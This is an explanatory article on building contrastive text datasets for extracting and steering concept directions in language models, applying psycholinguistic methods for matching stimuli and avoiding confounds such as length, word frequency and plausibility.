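# Building contrastive concept datasets for language models: lessons from stimulus design in psycholinguistics

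## Contrastive datasets, concept directions and experimental stimuli

A contrastive concept dataset is a collection of texts in two versions, one expressing a concept such as anger and the other not. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, run a model on both versions and compare its internal states to learn how it represents the concept. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, also work with paired sentences. In both fields, the two versions should differ only in the thing under study.

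Even a very short text can confound a concept with the word for it. Suppose a simple classifier, using only a model's internal states, tells "I am furious" apart from a neutral sentence. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that the model may represent the speaker's anger or merely the word "furious", and the result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. If a monitor for angry customers responded only to the word, it would miss those who complain without using it and would flag harmless text that contains it, such as a dictionary entry.

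### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, using information from that position and earlier ones. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers.

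Information moves only forward through the text, so the activation at the token "I" cannot reflect the word "furious" two words later. Only the last position has access to the whole input. A researcher therefore has to choose which token positions to examine, as well as which layers.

### The extraction recipe

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, set out the usual procedure. The researcher starts with contrastive pairs: two texts that differ in whether, or how far, they express the concept. In their data a pair is one prompt with two responses, one showing a trait such as power seeking and one without it. Free-form sentences work too, and the negative text may express the opposite of the concept or simply leave it out, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. Next the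 researcher runs the model on every text and stores the activation at a chosen layer and position. The last step is to average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation of a positive text and h⁻ is that of a negative one. Researchers take the difference in means, d, as the concept direction, a direction in activation space that represents the concept. For example, if activations had only two numbers, positives of (4, 1) and (2, 3) would average (3, 2), negatives of (1, 2) and (1, 0) would average (1, 1), and d would be (2, 1).

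The pairing does not affect this sum, so swapping the two negatives between pairs leaves d unchanged. Pairing matters earlier, when the author writes the examples, because the author has to keep the topic and characters the same within each pair while changing the concept.

Researchers read activations at different positions and layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over all positions in each short story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) added "I feel:" to the end of each sentence and read the activation at the colon. They picked the layer by cross-validation, fitting the direction on some of the sentences and scoring each layer on the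 rest.

The choice of which tokens to measure can change the result. Tagliabue and colleagues also included sentences about injuries that cause no pain. At the final token, these scored between the painful sentences and the other controls, and averaging over all tokens moved them closer to the other controls. They suggest that the model may not have fully processed the negation by the final token, which comes very soon after it.

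Both teams then cleaned the direction d by removing the top principal components of activations on texts without the concept, using enough components to explain half of the variance in those activations.

A researcher can use the direction d as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a label from activations. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with d, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In the toy example, an activation of (3, 0) scores 6 and one of (0, 1) scores 1, and a cut-off between them turns scores into labels. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing. Tagliabue and colleagues obtained values between 0.93 and 1.00 in 25 models on their more freely worded sentences.

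A trained linear probe also scores texts by their dot product with a direction, but it finds that direction differently. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares difference in means with a probe whose training algorithm turns each score into a probability and adjusts the direction to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Difference in means uses only the two averages, whereas training takes account of individual examples and can put a great deal of weight on a small feature if that feature sorts the labels reliably. Training doesn't prevent the problem of "furious", since a word that occurs in every positive text and no negative one is an excellent feature for sorting them. The simpler method, difference in means, loses little accuracy. In these tests, with 144 training examples per concept, it was among the best at detecting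 concepts.

The same direction also serves for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations to change the output:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) give Qwen3-8B a real user's request to argue that it is better than similar systems. They steer with a direction that runs from overclaiming to honesty about one's limits. The model offers to explain its capabilities and limitations when steered toward honesty, and calls itself "the ultimate genius" when steered toward overclaiming. Steering shows that a direction affects what the model writes, which a probe alone cannot show. However, it does not remove the first ambiguity, as Keeman notes, because a direction built from emotion words might change the output through those words.

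### Who writes the texts

Some datasets have a single author. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all 480 texts of *AIPsy-Affect*. They include 192 emotional scenes, each paired with a neutral version. In one pair, a father has the papers for his daughter's college fund in front of him. In the angry version, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother co-signed the account and the six entries are automatic deposits. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long, and neither names an emotion.

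The core set in *The Pain Axis* has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories are kinds of pain, and five are controls, such as fear or painless bodily sensations, that each share one property with pain. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote two versions of the set, one from a rigid template in which only one or two key words change and one in freer language.

Language models now write the largest sets. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they were studying, write about 205,000 stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand, or roughly one story in 700. They found that their directions responded most strongly mostly in the emotional passages, but they still expected some confounds from the dataset to remain.

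Scherbakov and colleagues automated more of the process. A person supplies one sentence describing a concept and its opposite, and a language model invents a shared setup, then writes both stories from it. They did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, with 1,000 stories on each side, at about $0.48 per pair. They say the labor of collecting pairs by hand had limited the method to a few concepts at a time.

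Most sets are far smaller than that, ordinarily a few dozen to about a thousand pairs per concept. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language-model agent writes 25 sentence pairs whenever it needs a direction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept, as simple as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with another language model supplying the subjects. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) draws on about 250 pairs per concept from a pool that 14 language models wrote, and keeps a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label. Anderson and colleagues use 1,000 pairs per behavior and hold back 200 for testing.

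### The vocabulary of experimental design

*Developing an Experiment* (Stowe and Kaan, 2006), a handbook for psycholinguistics students, describes a hypothetical researcher studying how people read ambiguous sentences. Someone who has read only "The hairdresser recognized the grocer and the doctor" cannot tell whether the hairdresser recognized both people or the doctor is the subject of a new clause. The researcher writes two endings, "in the store", which makes "and" join two noun phrases, and "spotted the plumber", which makes it join two clauses. If readers immediately assume that the hairdresser recognized both people, they should slow down at "spotted".

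The two sentences together form one item, the unit of experimental material (Stowe and Kaan call it an item set). Each version is a condition. Another item has the same two conditions but involves a dentist, a nurse and a patient. In Keeman's dataset, the college-fund scene is an item with two conditions, emotional and neutral.

A confound is a property other than the one under study that differs systematically between the conditions. In the hairdresser item, the second sentence is longer, its last words are rarer, and a doctor spotting a plumber may be less plausible than an encounter in a store. Any of these differences could slow readers down even if the grammar had no effect, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the slowdown to the grammar. Stowe and Kaan distinguish confounds from noise, which is variation among sentences and readers that makes a real difference harder to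 find.

Matching means making the conditions equal on properties other than the one studied. Word length is rarely identical in every pair, so for most experiments Stowe and Kaan accept conditions whose averages and spreads agree, provided a statistical test of the difference is far from significant, for example with a p-value above 0.2. They also describe a neater solution, which is to keep the plumber in both conditions and put a comma after "grocer" in one of them. Both conditions then contain the same words, but the experiment no longer includes a sentence in which "and" joins two people.

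Researchers can count a word's letters and look up how common it is, but no database lists the plausibility of a new sentence. They therefore norm their items by having independent readers rate or complete them before the experiment. Stowe and Kaan advise writing more sentences than the experiment needs, keeping those with the highest and most consistent ratings, and excluding the raters from the experiment.

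Counterbalancing means arranging the items so that each nuisance property occurs equally often in each condition. The handbook's method is the Latin square. With two conditions, half the participants read the hairdresser item with the first ending and the dentist item with the second, and the other half get the reverse. No participant reads both versions of an item, but each item appears equally often in both conditions, so nothing specific to the hairdresser item can favor either condition.

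### Human readers and frozen models

The Latin square shows each participant only one version of an item, because people who see both remember the first, get bored, and begin to guess what the experiment is about, after which they no longer read normally. Stowe and Kaan say that participants can remember words from an experimental list days or even months later. They therefore recommend about two unrelated filler sentences for every experimental one, and a scrambled order so that fatigue and practice affect all conditions alike.

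A frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change, does not have these problems as long as it reads each text as a separate prompt. It starts every prompt from the same state, so it can process both versions of every item in any order, and fillers are unnecessary. Order matters only if the researcher puts several items into one prompt.

Wording needs more care with language models than with people. A reading-time experiment records how long a response takes, so a confound matters only if it affects that time. An activation has thousands of numbers, and any regularity in the texts can affect them, even a punctuation habit that no reader would notice. If the regularity correlates with the label, it becomes part of the difference in means. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as ways positive and negative texts often differ by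 accident.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much a text's choice of words reveals without a language model. He used static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context, and averaged them over each text, discarding word order. One test used stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model instructed never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. On new topics, the averages still separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and they picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of the stories, where guessing would get about 8%. A story that avoids the word "grief" can still mention a funeral or an empty chair. On the freely worded sentences of *The Pain Axis*, the averages reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The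 models therefore have information that the averages lack, but the experiment leaves open how much of a model's own direction rests on vocabulary.

Cruder cues can also predict a label. According to *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a classifier using six surface features, covering negation, hedging and length, separates correct from incorrect answers in the TruthfulQA benchmark with an AUROC of 0.715, without access to the questions. A probe trained on these answers could use the same pattern, which a person reading them for content could easily overlook.

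## What the difference between two sets of texts contains

A property such as length or negation contributes to the concept direction by an amount that depends on how much the two sets of texts differ in that property and on how the model represents it.

### The difference in means as a sum

Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of contributions. Every text shares a baseline b, each property of the text adds something of its own, and a remainder e varies from text to text:

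h = b + s·c + p₁·v₁ + p₂·v₂ + … + e

Here s is how strongly the text expresses the concept, and c is the concept's own direction in the model. The numbers p₁, p₂ and so on measure other properties, such as length in tokens, and v₁ and v₂ are the changes in activation that one unit of each property produces. Averaging each set and subtracting gives

d = Δs·c + Δp₁·v₁ + Δp₂·v₂ + … + Δe

where Δ means the average over the positive texts minus the average over the negative texts. The baseline cancels. So does any property with the same average in both sets, even one that the model represents very strongly. Every other property stays in d, in proportion to its gap. Labeling errors enter through the same formula, since a mislabeled text reduces Δs.

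For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the concept adds 3 to the first. The positive texts are also 8 tokens longer on average, and each token adds 0.25 to the second number. Length then adds 8 × 0.25 = 2, so d is (3, 2) instead of (3, 0). The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83, which is an angle of 34 degrees.

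Even with a cosine of 0.83, a probe built from this direction gives scores that depend heavily on length. The concept adds 3 × 3 = 9 to a text's score and each extra token adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so 18 extra tokens raise a neutral text's score as much as the concept would. Steering with d also pushes the model along the length axis as far as 8 extra tokens would. Small gaps can add up to an error of the same size. Sixteen properties that each contribute half a unit, all in perpendicular directions, give a combined error of 2 units.

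Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show this kind of confound in image generation. They steer an image generator by adding a difference in means to the output of its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into vectors. When they asked a language model to write prompts for an age direction, it could produce pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man", and the resulting direction changed gender as well as age. They then asked for balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaged only the vectors for the words "young" and "old". The new direction changed age with much less effect on gender. Because they changed both the prompts and the averaging, the example does not show how much each change helped.

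In a language model, the confound can be the model's own answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested models on whether one statement follows from another. Told that Alice is married to Bob, a small Llama model accepted that Alice is married to Alice, and it failed on all 4,957 items whose correct answer was "contradiction". The usual way to correct such failures is to steer with the average activation of successful cases minus that of failing cases. But on these items, the model succeeds exactly when it outputs "contradiction". Because success and that output coincide on every example (a problem called aliasing), the subtraction cannot separate better reasoning from a preference for one word.

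Steering only the contradiction items raised accuracy on them to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to valid inferences, such as concluding from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice. The Llama model's accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it now called many of them contradictions. Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead, which finds the main axis of variation in the activations, still lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

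### Why more pairs do not remove a confound

Collecting more pairs reduces Δe, the part of the difference due to chance. Suppose the length gap in the earlier example averages 8 tokens, with a standard deviation of 20 tokens across pairs. With 25 independent pairs, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 tokens, or 1 unit of activation. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.4 tokens, or 0.1 units. As the number of pairs grows, the second coordinate of d therefore converges to 2, which is the wrong value. This is why Sofroniew and colleagues could still expect confounds in a set of 205,000 stories.

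Brain researchers face the same limit when they average repeated measurements. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) explain in *Donders is dead* that averaging removes other activity only if that activity varies randomly and is uncorrelated with the activity under study. A habit that an author follows in every positive text does not vary randomly, so averaging the texts does not remove it.

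Equal average lengths remove the error. If both sets average 40 tokens, the length term is zero, d is (3, 0), and its cosine with the concept's own direction is 1. The author does not need to know how the model represents length, or at which layer. Each pair does not have to match exactly, since a pair with a longer positive text can offset one with a longer negative text.

The last point depends on each token having the same effect. If the first 20 tokens change the activation more than the next 20, a set of 20-token and 60-token texts will have a different average activation from a set of 40-token texts, even though their average lengths are the same. This is a reason to match the spread of lengths as well as the average, as Stowe and Kaan do.

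The method of averaging also determines which differences between the sets matter. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) pools the tokens of all positive responses and averages them, then does the same for the negative responses. A 200-token response therefore carries ten times the weight of a 20-token one. If the long positive responses are mostly about medicine and the long negative ones are not, the resulting direction will include medicine even when the same number of responses in each set discuss it.

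### Subtraction in psychology and brain imaging

Psychologists have interpreted differences between conditions in this way since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders wanted to measure how long individual mental operations take. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes three kinds of task he compared. In the first, a person presses a button when a light comes on. In the second, there are two lights, and the person responds to only one. In the third, each light has its own button. Subtracting the response time in the first task from that in the second gives the time needed to tell the lights apart, and subtracting the second from the third gives the time needed to choose a response.

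Donders wrote that the idea was to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action". He also had doubts about it, which Alexander and colleagues quote. He wrote that people who enter a room from different sides to do something there are unlikely to take equally long to leave by a third door. Likewise, the later part of a process may depend on how it began.

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) gives the requirements for the subtraction. One task must consist of process A, and the other of A and B. The time for the second task must be the sum of the times for A and B. A must also take as long with B as it does alone, an assumption called pure insertion. Sternberg notes that researchers using the method have often tested neither whether the times add nor whether pure insertion holds.

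Both can be tested with four tasks in place of two. Start with a basic task, make a second by adding process B, a third by adding process C, and a fourth by adding both. If the contributions simply add, B must lengthen the response by the same amount whether or not C is present:

T(B and C) − T(C) = T(B) − T(basic)

The four tasks use every combination of B and C, which experimenters call crossing the two. Sternberg warns that a series of increasingly complex tasks cannot replace this design. Such a series lacks the task that has C but not B, so the only available check is whether the two successive increases sum to the total increase, which is true by arithmetic regardless of what happens in the mind.

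Brain imaging applied the same subtraction to brain activity instead of response times. Researchers scan people during a task and a control task, subtract one image from the other, and attribute what remains to the extra mental process. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues argue that pure insertion does not hold in the brain. They varied object recognition and name retrieval independently and found that the two interacted. Object recognition produced a very different response in the inferotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, when people also retrieved the object's name. Name retrieval alone did not activate the region, so researchers who compared it only with a control task would have concluded that the region played no part in it.

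Friston and colleagues recommend measuring both the main effect of a process, which is its effect averaged over the other conditions, and the interaction, which is how much that effect changes from one condition to another. Despite their criticism, a recent primer, *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, still presents subtraction as a useful starting point for imaging and offers interaction designs as an alternative.

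### Interactions in a language model

The additive formula rests on a similar assumption about texts: that anger changes an activation by the same amount in a short story and a long one, or in the first person and the third. Because each layer of a language model adds to the vector, an activation is exactly a sum over layers. But what each layer adds depends nonlinearly on the vector it receives, so it may not divide into one part for anger and another for grammatical person.

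Truth and negation provide a convenient test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms. "Paris is in France" is affirmative and true, "Paris is in Spain" is affirmative and false, and adding "not" to each yields a negated false statement and a negated true one. The design gives two truth directions:

t(affirmative) = mean(affirmative true) − mean(affirmative false)

t(negated) = mean(negated true) − mean(negated false)

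If the effects of truth and negation simply added, the difference between true and false statements would be the same for affirmative and negated statements, apart from chance. The sum of these two differences gives a general truth direction, which corresponds to the main effect described by Friston and colleagues, and subtracting one from the other gives the interaction.

When negation is equally common among the true and false statements, it isn't a confound, but the direction a researcher gets still depends on how common it is. Suppose t(affirmative) is (3, 1) and t(negated) is (3, −1). A dataset with only affirmative statements yields (3, 1). One in which 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones are affirmative yields (3, 0.8), and an even split in both sets yields (3, 0).

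A larger interaction can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. If t(affirmative) is (1, 3) and t(negated) is (1, −3), a probe built from affirmative statements would score true affirmative statements 1 + 9 = 10 points above false ones. On negated statements the gap would be 1 − 9 = −8, so the false ones would score higher.

Interactions can also occur at the level of single words. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides the representation of a word such as "walk" into a part that belongs to the word in all its uses, a part that belongs to all verbs, and an interaction specific to "walk" as a verb. The paper tests whether its measure can find such interactions using an artificial language with 60 word forms and four word classes. Each combination of form and class has its own random vector, with the shared contributions of the form and the class removed. The experiment sets the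 strengths of the three parts independently to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and trains small models on the resulting languages, whose interactions are known. The paper concludes that word representations in real language models are both abstract and holistic, meaning that they contain shared parts and parts specific to the combination.

The difference in means is still well defined when interactions exist. It is the average effect of the concept over the mix of texts in the dataset, plus the effects of any confounds. A researcher who wants to use the direction on other texts has to vary the relevant properties and compare the resulting directions.

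### Removing a confound afterwards

If the texts already exist, a researcher can try to take the confound out of the direction instead of the data. The simplest way is projection. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the confound's direction. The corrected direction is

d′ = d − (d·v)v

In the length example, v is (0, 1) and d·v is 2, so the correction turns (3, 2) into (3, 0).

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a confound to test how well such corrections work. They took ten concepts from AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and sorted the examples into five topics by clustering their activations. One dataset kept the natural proportions of the topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A language model then rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 on each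 of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

The uncorrected method, grand-mean centering, is similar to difference in means. It subtracts the average over all concepts from the average for one concept. It scored 0.565 with the natural proportions and 0.306 with the skewed data. The direction computed from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. If the rest of that direction were purely the concept, it would contain almost 5 units of topic for every 3 units of concept.

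Projecting out the topic direction, which the team located using topic labels, brought the score on skewed data to 0.583. The team's own method, contrastive covariance steering, does not use topic labels and scored 0.543. That is 88% of the roughly 0.62 it achieved with the natural proportions. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

On these figures, correction recovers most of the lost performance. Projection with labels did slightly better than the uncorrected method did on the natural mix, but that mix was not equalized and may have had topic gaps of its own. Anyone with topic labels and enough examples of each topic can also select a balanced dataset from the start. The label-free method is more useful for confounds that nobody has labeled, but it still scored lower on the skewed data than on the natural mix.

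This method replaces topic labels with an assumption about other concepts. For each concept it computes the scatter S, a matrix that records how far the activations spread in every direction around the average over all concepts. It then forms

A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts)

and keeps only the directions in which A is largest. The number r sets how heavily the spread of the other concepts counts. If examples of the other concepts also vary by topic, the topic direction receives a large penalty and drops out. If only the target's examples differ in some respect, such as a phrase that their author uses nowhere else, there is nothing to penalize, and the method treats the phrase as part of the concept. The opposite mistake is possible too. A dataset about grief could lose part of its signal if the other concepts included sadness and loneliness.

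In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts and found that five to ten gave most of the benefit. The score peaked at 20 and was lower at 50. An ordinary contrastive dataset, with one positive and one negative set, has only one comparison class. The researchers also warn that the scatter becomes unreliable when there are few examples per concept.

Hiramatsu and colleagues search for unwanted components in the differences themselves. They match each token's activation in the positive set to the most similar activation in the negative set and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference as a sum of a few reusable directions, and steer the model with each direction to see what it does. In a vector built from unsafe and safe responses, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these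 changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. This approach does not require a list of confounds in advance, but a person or another language model must interpret the components and decide which ones do not belong to the concept.

All of these corrections become harder when the confound's direction overlaps with the concept's. The two were perpendicular in the length example, but suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0) and length points along (0.6, 0.8). With 3 units of concept and 2 of length, d is (4.2, 1.6), and its cosine with the concept is 0.93. Projecting out length leaves (1.92, −1.44), which lowers the cosine to 0.80, because the projection removes the part of the concept that lies along the length direction as well as the length error. If the two sets of texts had matched in length, d would have been (3, 0).

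Even that direction would respond to length, because the overlap is in the model, not the texts. Each unit of length would add 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to a probe's score. A researcher who needs a score that doesn't depend on length has a reason to project length out even after matching the texts, though this also removes some of the concept's signal.

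## Matching pairs so that they differ in one respect

Matching the two sets while writing them avoids many later corrections to the dataset. Psycholinguists first write each item's versions together, so that the versions share most of their words. They then make sure the words that have to differ are alike in other respects.

Stowe and Kaan give an example of two lists written without the first stage. In one list, "and" joins two nouns, as in "Kim kissed Tom and me", and in the other it joins two clauses, as in "Laura picked up Peter and we went to Antarctica together". The lists also differ in length, complexity and plausibility, and any of these could change reading times. Both versions of the hairdresser item contain the same hairdresser, grocer and doctor, so only their endings still need matching.

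### Length, frequency and plausibility

Stowe and Kaan recommend measuring length in letters when people read silently, and in syllables when they listen or read aloud.

Word frequencies need to be matched on a logarithmic scale. In a collection of 17.9 million words, "beaker" occurs 33 times and "basket" 428 times, while "woman" occurs 15,241 times and "child" 19,389 times. The difference between "woman" and "child" is ten times as large as the difference between "beaker" and "basket", yet most people could not say which of "woman" and "child" is more common, and "basket" is plainly more familiar than "beaker". The base-10 logarithm of the count per million words is 0.27 for "beaker", 1.38 for "basket", 2.93 for "woman" and 3.03 for "child", so "woman" and "child" match much more closely on this scale than "beaker" and "basket" do. Researchers also have to decide whether to count one form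 of a word or all its forms together, since "dies" is much rarer than "died".

The handbook compares "John ate the bananas and apples" with "John ate the bananas and sneezed" to show that paired sentences can also differ in plausibility. The second sentence ends in a verb, which may be the difference the researcher wants to study, but it also describes something odd, as norming would reveal.

The researcher then puts all the numbers in a spreadsheet and moves items between conditions until the averages nearly match. In the handbook's sample table, the two conditions average 6.6 and 6.5 for length, 1.47 and 1.45 for log frequency, and 6.8 and 6.7 for rated plausibility.

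### Matching item by item or set by set

In *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020), Jack Taylor compares two ways to match stimuli, using a simulated database of 1,000 faces. He wants 50 male and 50 female faces that are similar in age and width, although the female faces are narrower on average. Item-wise matching pairs each female face with a male face within one year of her age and half a unit of her width. For distribution-wise matching, Taylor's code draws 20,000 random samples of 50 male and 50 female faces, without pairing them, and keeps the sample in which the male and female distributions overlap most. The best sample had an overlap of 0.91 for age and 0.84 for width, where 1 means identical distributions.

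A difference in means depends only on averages, but distribution-wise matching can still leave it biased, because Taylor's procedure handles each property separately. Two sets of texts can have the same lengths and the same word frequencies while the rare words occur in the long texts of one set and the short texts of the other. If the model responds differently to a rare word in a long text, the average activations will differ. Item-wise matching prevents this, because each text has a partner that is similar in both respects. It also reduces noise. If both versions of an item take place in a kitchen, the kitchen's effect on the activations largely cancels within the pair.

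A tolerance alone does not guarantee equal averages. If the author allows a difference of three tokens and the positive text is always longer, every pair passes, but the sets still differ by up to three tokens on average. The author needs to check the sign of the differences as well as their size. Taylor notes that researchers can combine the two methods.

*LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) is an R package that searches a database for matched words. The user specifies the property to vary and the properties to hold constant, with a tolerance for each. The program draws a random word for one condition, then looks in each of the other conditions for an unused word within the tolerances. If any condition has no match, it drops the first word and draws another.

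The package can also suggest replacements for one word in a sentence. For "butterfly" in "The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before", it offers "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery", which have the same length and similar frequency and concreteness, but which people learn later in life. The researcher still has to choose the one that fits the sentence, which here is "satellite".

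*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the best matched subsets is a provably difficult computing problem. The programs therefore take different shortcuts. MATCH builds pairs one at a time, undoes unsuccessful choices, and skips branches of the search that cannot improve the result. SOS starts with random sets and makes random swaps that bring the sets closer together overall. BALI uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines candidate lists and keeps the better ones. According to the MRC CBU Language Wiki's *Match* page, users can give more weight to the properties they consider more important. Researchers who use a program can still choose among equally well-matched sets, and Liben-Nowell and colleagues show that this choice can even reverse a result.

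These programs exist because researchers had to choose from a fixed set of words. *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* describes a formal version of this selection, which researchers had done by hand. Someone building a concept dataset can instead rewrite a text that is too long. But selection becomes useful again when a language model writes the texts, because it can easily produce more than are needed. Someone who needs 500 pairs could generate 2,000 and have a program choose the 500 whose two texts match most closely in length and punctuation.

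### The growing list of variables

In *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) was already complaining about the number of properties to match. She also asked in the full title whether psycholinguists would be able to run any experiments at all by 1990. In *Predicting semantic priming at the item level*, Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2007) cite her article for the difficulty of finding words that vary in only one respect. They say that a researcher comparing common and rare words would have to match length, regularity of spelling, letter-pair frequency, first sound, number of similarly spelled words, meaningfulness and concreteness, among other things. Even a set matched on every known property would probably differ on one discovered later.

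Some of these properties are hard to separate from the one under study. Hutchison and colleagues give an example from priming, in which people recognize a word faster after a related one. "Mouse" makes people think of "cheese", whereas "gerbil" is related to "mouse" in meaning but is not a common association. It is hard to tell from such pairs which kind of relation produces more priming, because strongly associated words also tend to be more common, and rare words show more priming.

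The lists have grown along with the databases. *Stimulus Design is an Obstacle Course* (2010) supplies 280 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences, described on ten dimensions after three rounds of ratings. The dimensions include familiarity, naturalness, imageability, and the time people take to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. LexOPS has built-in data for about 262,000 English words, with measures ranging from rhyme to how humorous people find a word.

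### Why a non-significant test does not show a match

Stowe and Kaan's advice to aim for a large p-value reflects common practice, but Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) argue in *A common misapplication of statistical inference* that the practice is a mistake. In issues of *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013, they found 86 articles that reported known properties of the stimuli or participants. Of these, 58 ran significance tests on the properties, and 47 of those took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were equal.

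A significance test uses a random sample to draw a conclusion about a larger population. A researcher matching stimuli only needs to know about the stimuli themselves. If the worry is that the animate nouns in the experiment are more frequent than the inanimate ones, the researcher can check by comparing the two average frequencies, and it doesn't matter whether animate nouns are more frequent in English generally.

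The test result also depends heavily on the number of items. Suppose each condition has 20 texts, the positive texts are 3 tokens longer on average, and lengths within each condition have a standard deviation of 10 tokens. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/20), or about 3.2 tokens, so t is 0.95 and p is about 0.35. The set passes the handbook's threshold of 0.2. In the earlier example, where each token adds 0.25 to the activation, the 3-token gap adds 0.75 units of length to the direction, compared with 3 units of concept. With 2,000 texts per condition and the same gap, t is about 9.5 and the set fails, even though the error in the direction is the same. At that size, even a gap of 0.7 tokens would fail, though it adds less than 0.2 units of length.

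The test also doesn't measure how much the property affects the outcome. A 3-token difference in length is harmless if length barely changes the activations. Sassenhagen and Alday simulated experiments with 20 items per group and a large real effect, and found that testing nuisance properties this way could lead researchers to reject more than half of the studies unnecessarily.

They recommend reporting averages, spreads and standardized differences, and then including the nuisance properties in the statistical analysis of the results. For a concept direction, this would mean a regression that predicts each activation from both the label and the length. Its estimate of the concept's effect is

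d(adjusted) = d − Δp·v

where Δp is the length gap between the sets and v is the change in activation per token, estimated by comparing texts of different lengths within the same set. This can do better than projection when the concept and the confound overlap. In the earlier example with overlapping directions, projection turned (4.2, 1.6) into (1.92, −1.44). Subtracting only the estimated contribution of length, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), leaves (3, 0), which is the concept's own contribution.

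The adjustment assumes that length acts linearly, and it needs enough variation in length within each set to estimate v. If every positive text has 50 tokens and every negative text has 40, v cannot be estimated. When a nuisance property is closely correlated with the label, a regression cannot estimate their separate effects precisely, so Sassenhagen and Alday still advise matching first.

### What to match for a language model

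Many variables on the psycholinguists' list relate to human vision, hearing or memory. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, so some of these variables need a different measure and others are unnecessary.

| Variable for human readers | What to match for a model |
|---|---|
| Letters or syllables | Number of tokens |
| Word frequency | Frequency of the exact tokens, on a log scale |
| Rated plausibility | Probability under the model |
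| Concreteness, positivity, emotional intensity | The same properties, unless one of them is the concept |
| Similarly spelled words, letter-pair frequency | Usually nothing |
| Number of sounds, rhyme | Usually nothing |
| Typical response time, age at which people learn the word | Nothing |

Texts for a language model usually don't need to be matched on spelling and sound, because the model does not process individual letters or pronounce words. Researchers match words on response times and learning ages because these predict how easily people will process a word, so these variables can usually be dropped too. They may correlate with a word's frequency in the training data, but then frequency is the property to match. Variables of meaning still need to be matched because models represent meaning too. Some of the dropped variables can matter in particular datasets. For example, models learn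 from text which words rhyme, so rhyme would matter if the positive texts were poems and the negative ones prose.

Two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often keeps a common word whole but may break a rare one into several tokens. A set that contrasts "sad" with "disconsolate" could therefore differ in both token count and frequency. Capital letters and preceding spaces often change the token too, so a word may be a different token at the start of a sentence than in the middle. The frequency of the exact form is therefore more relevant than the combined frequency of all the word's forms.

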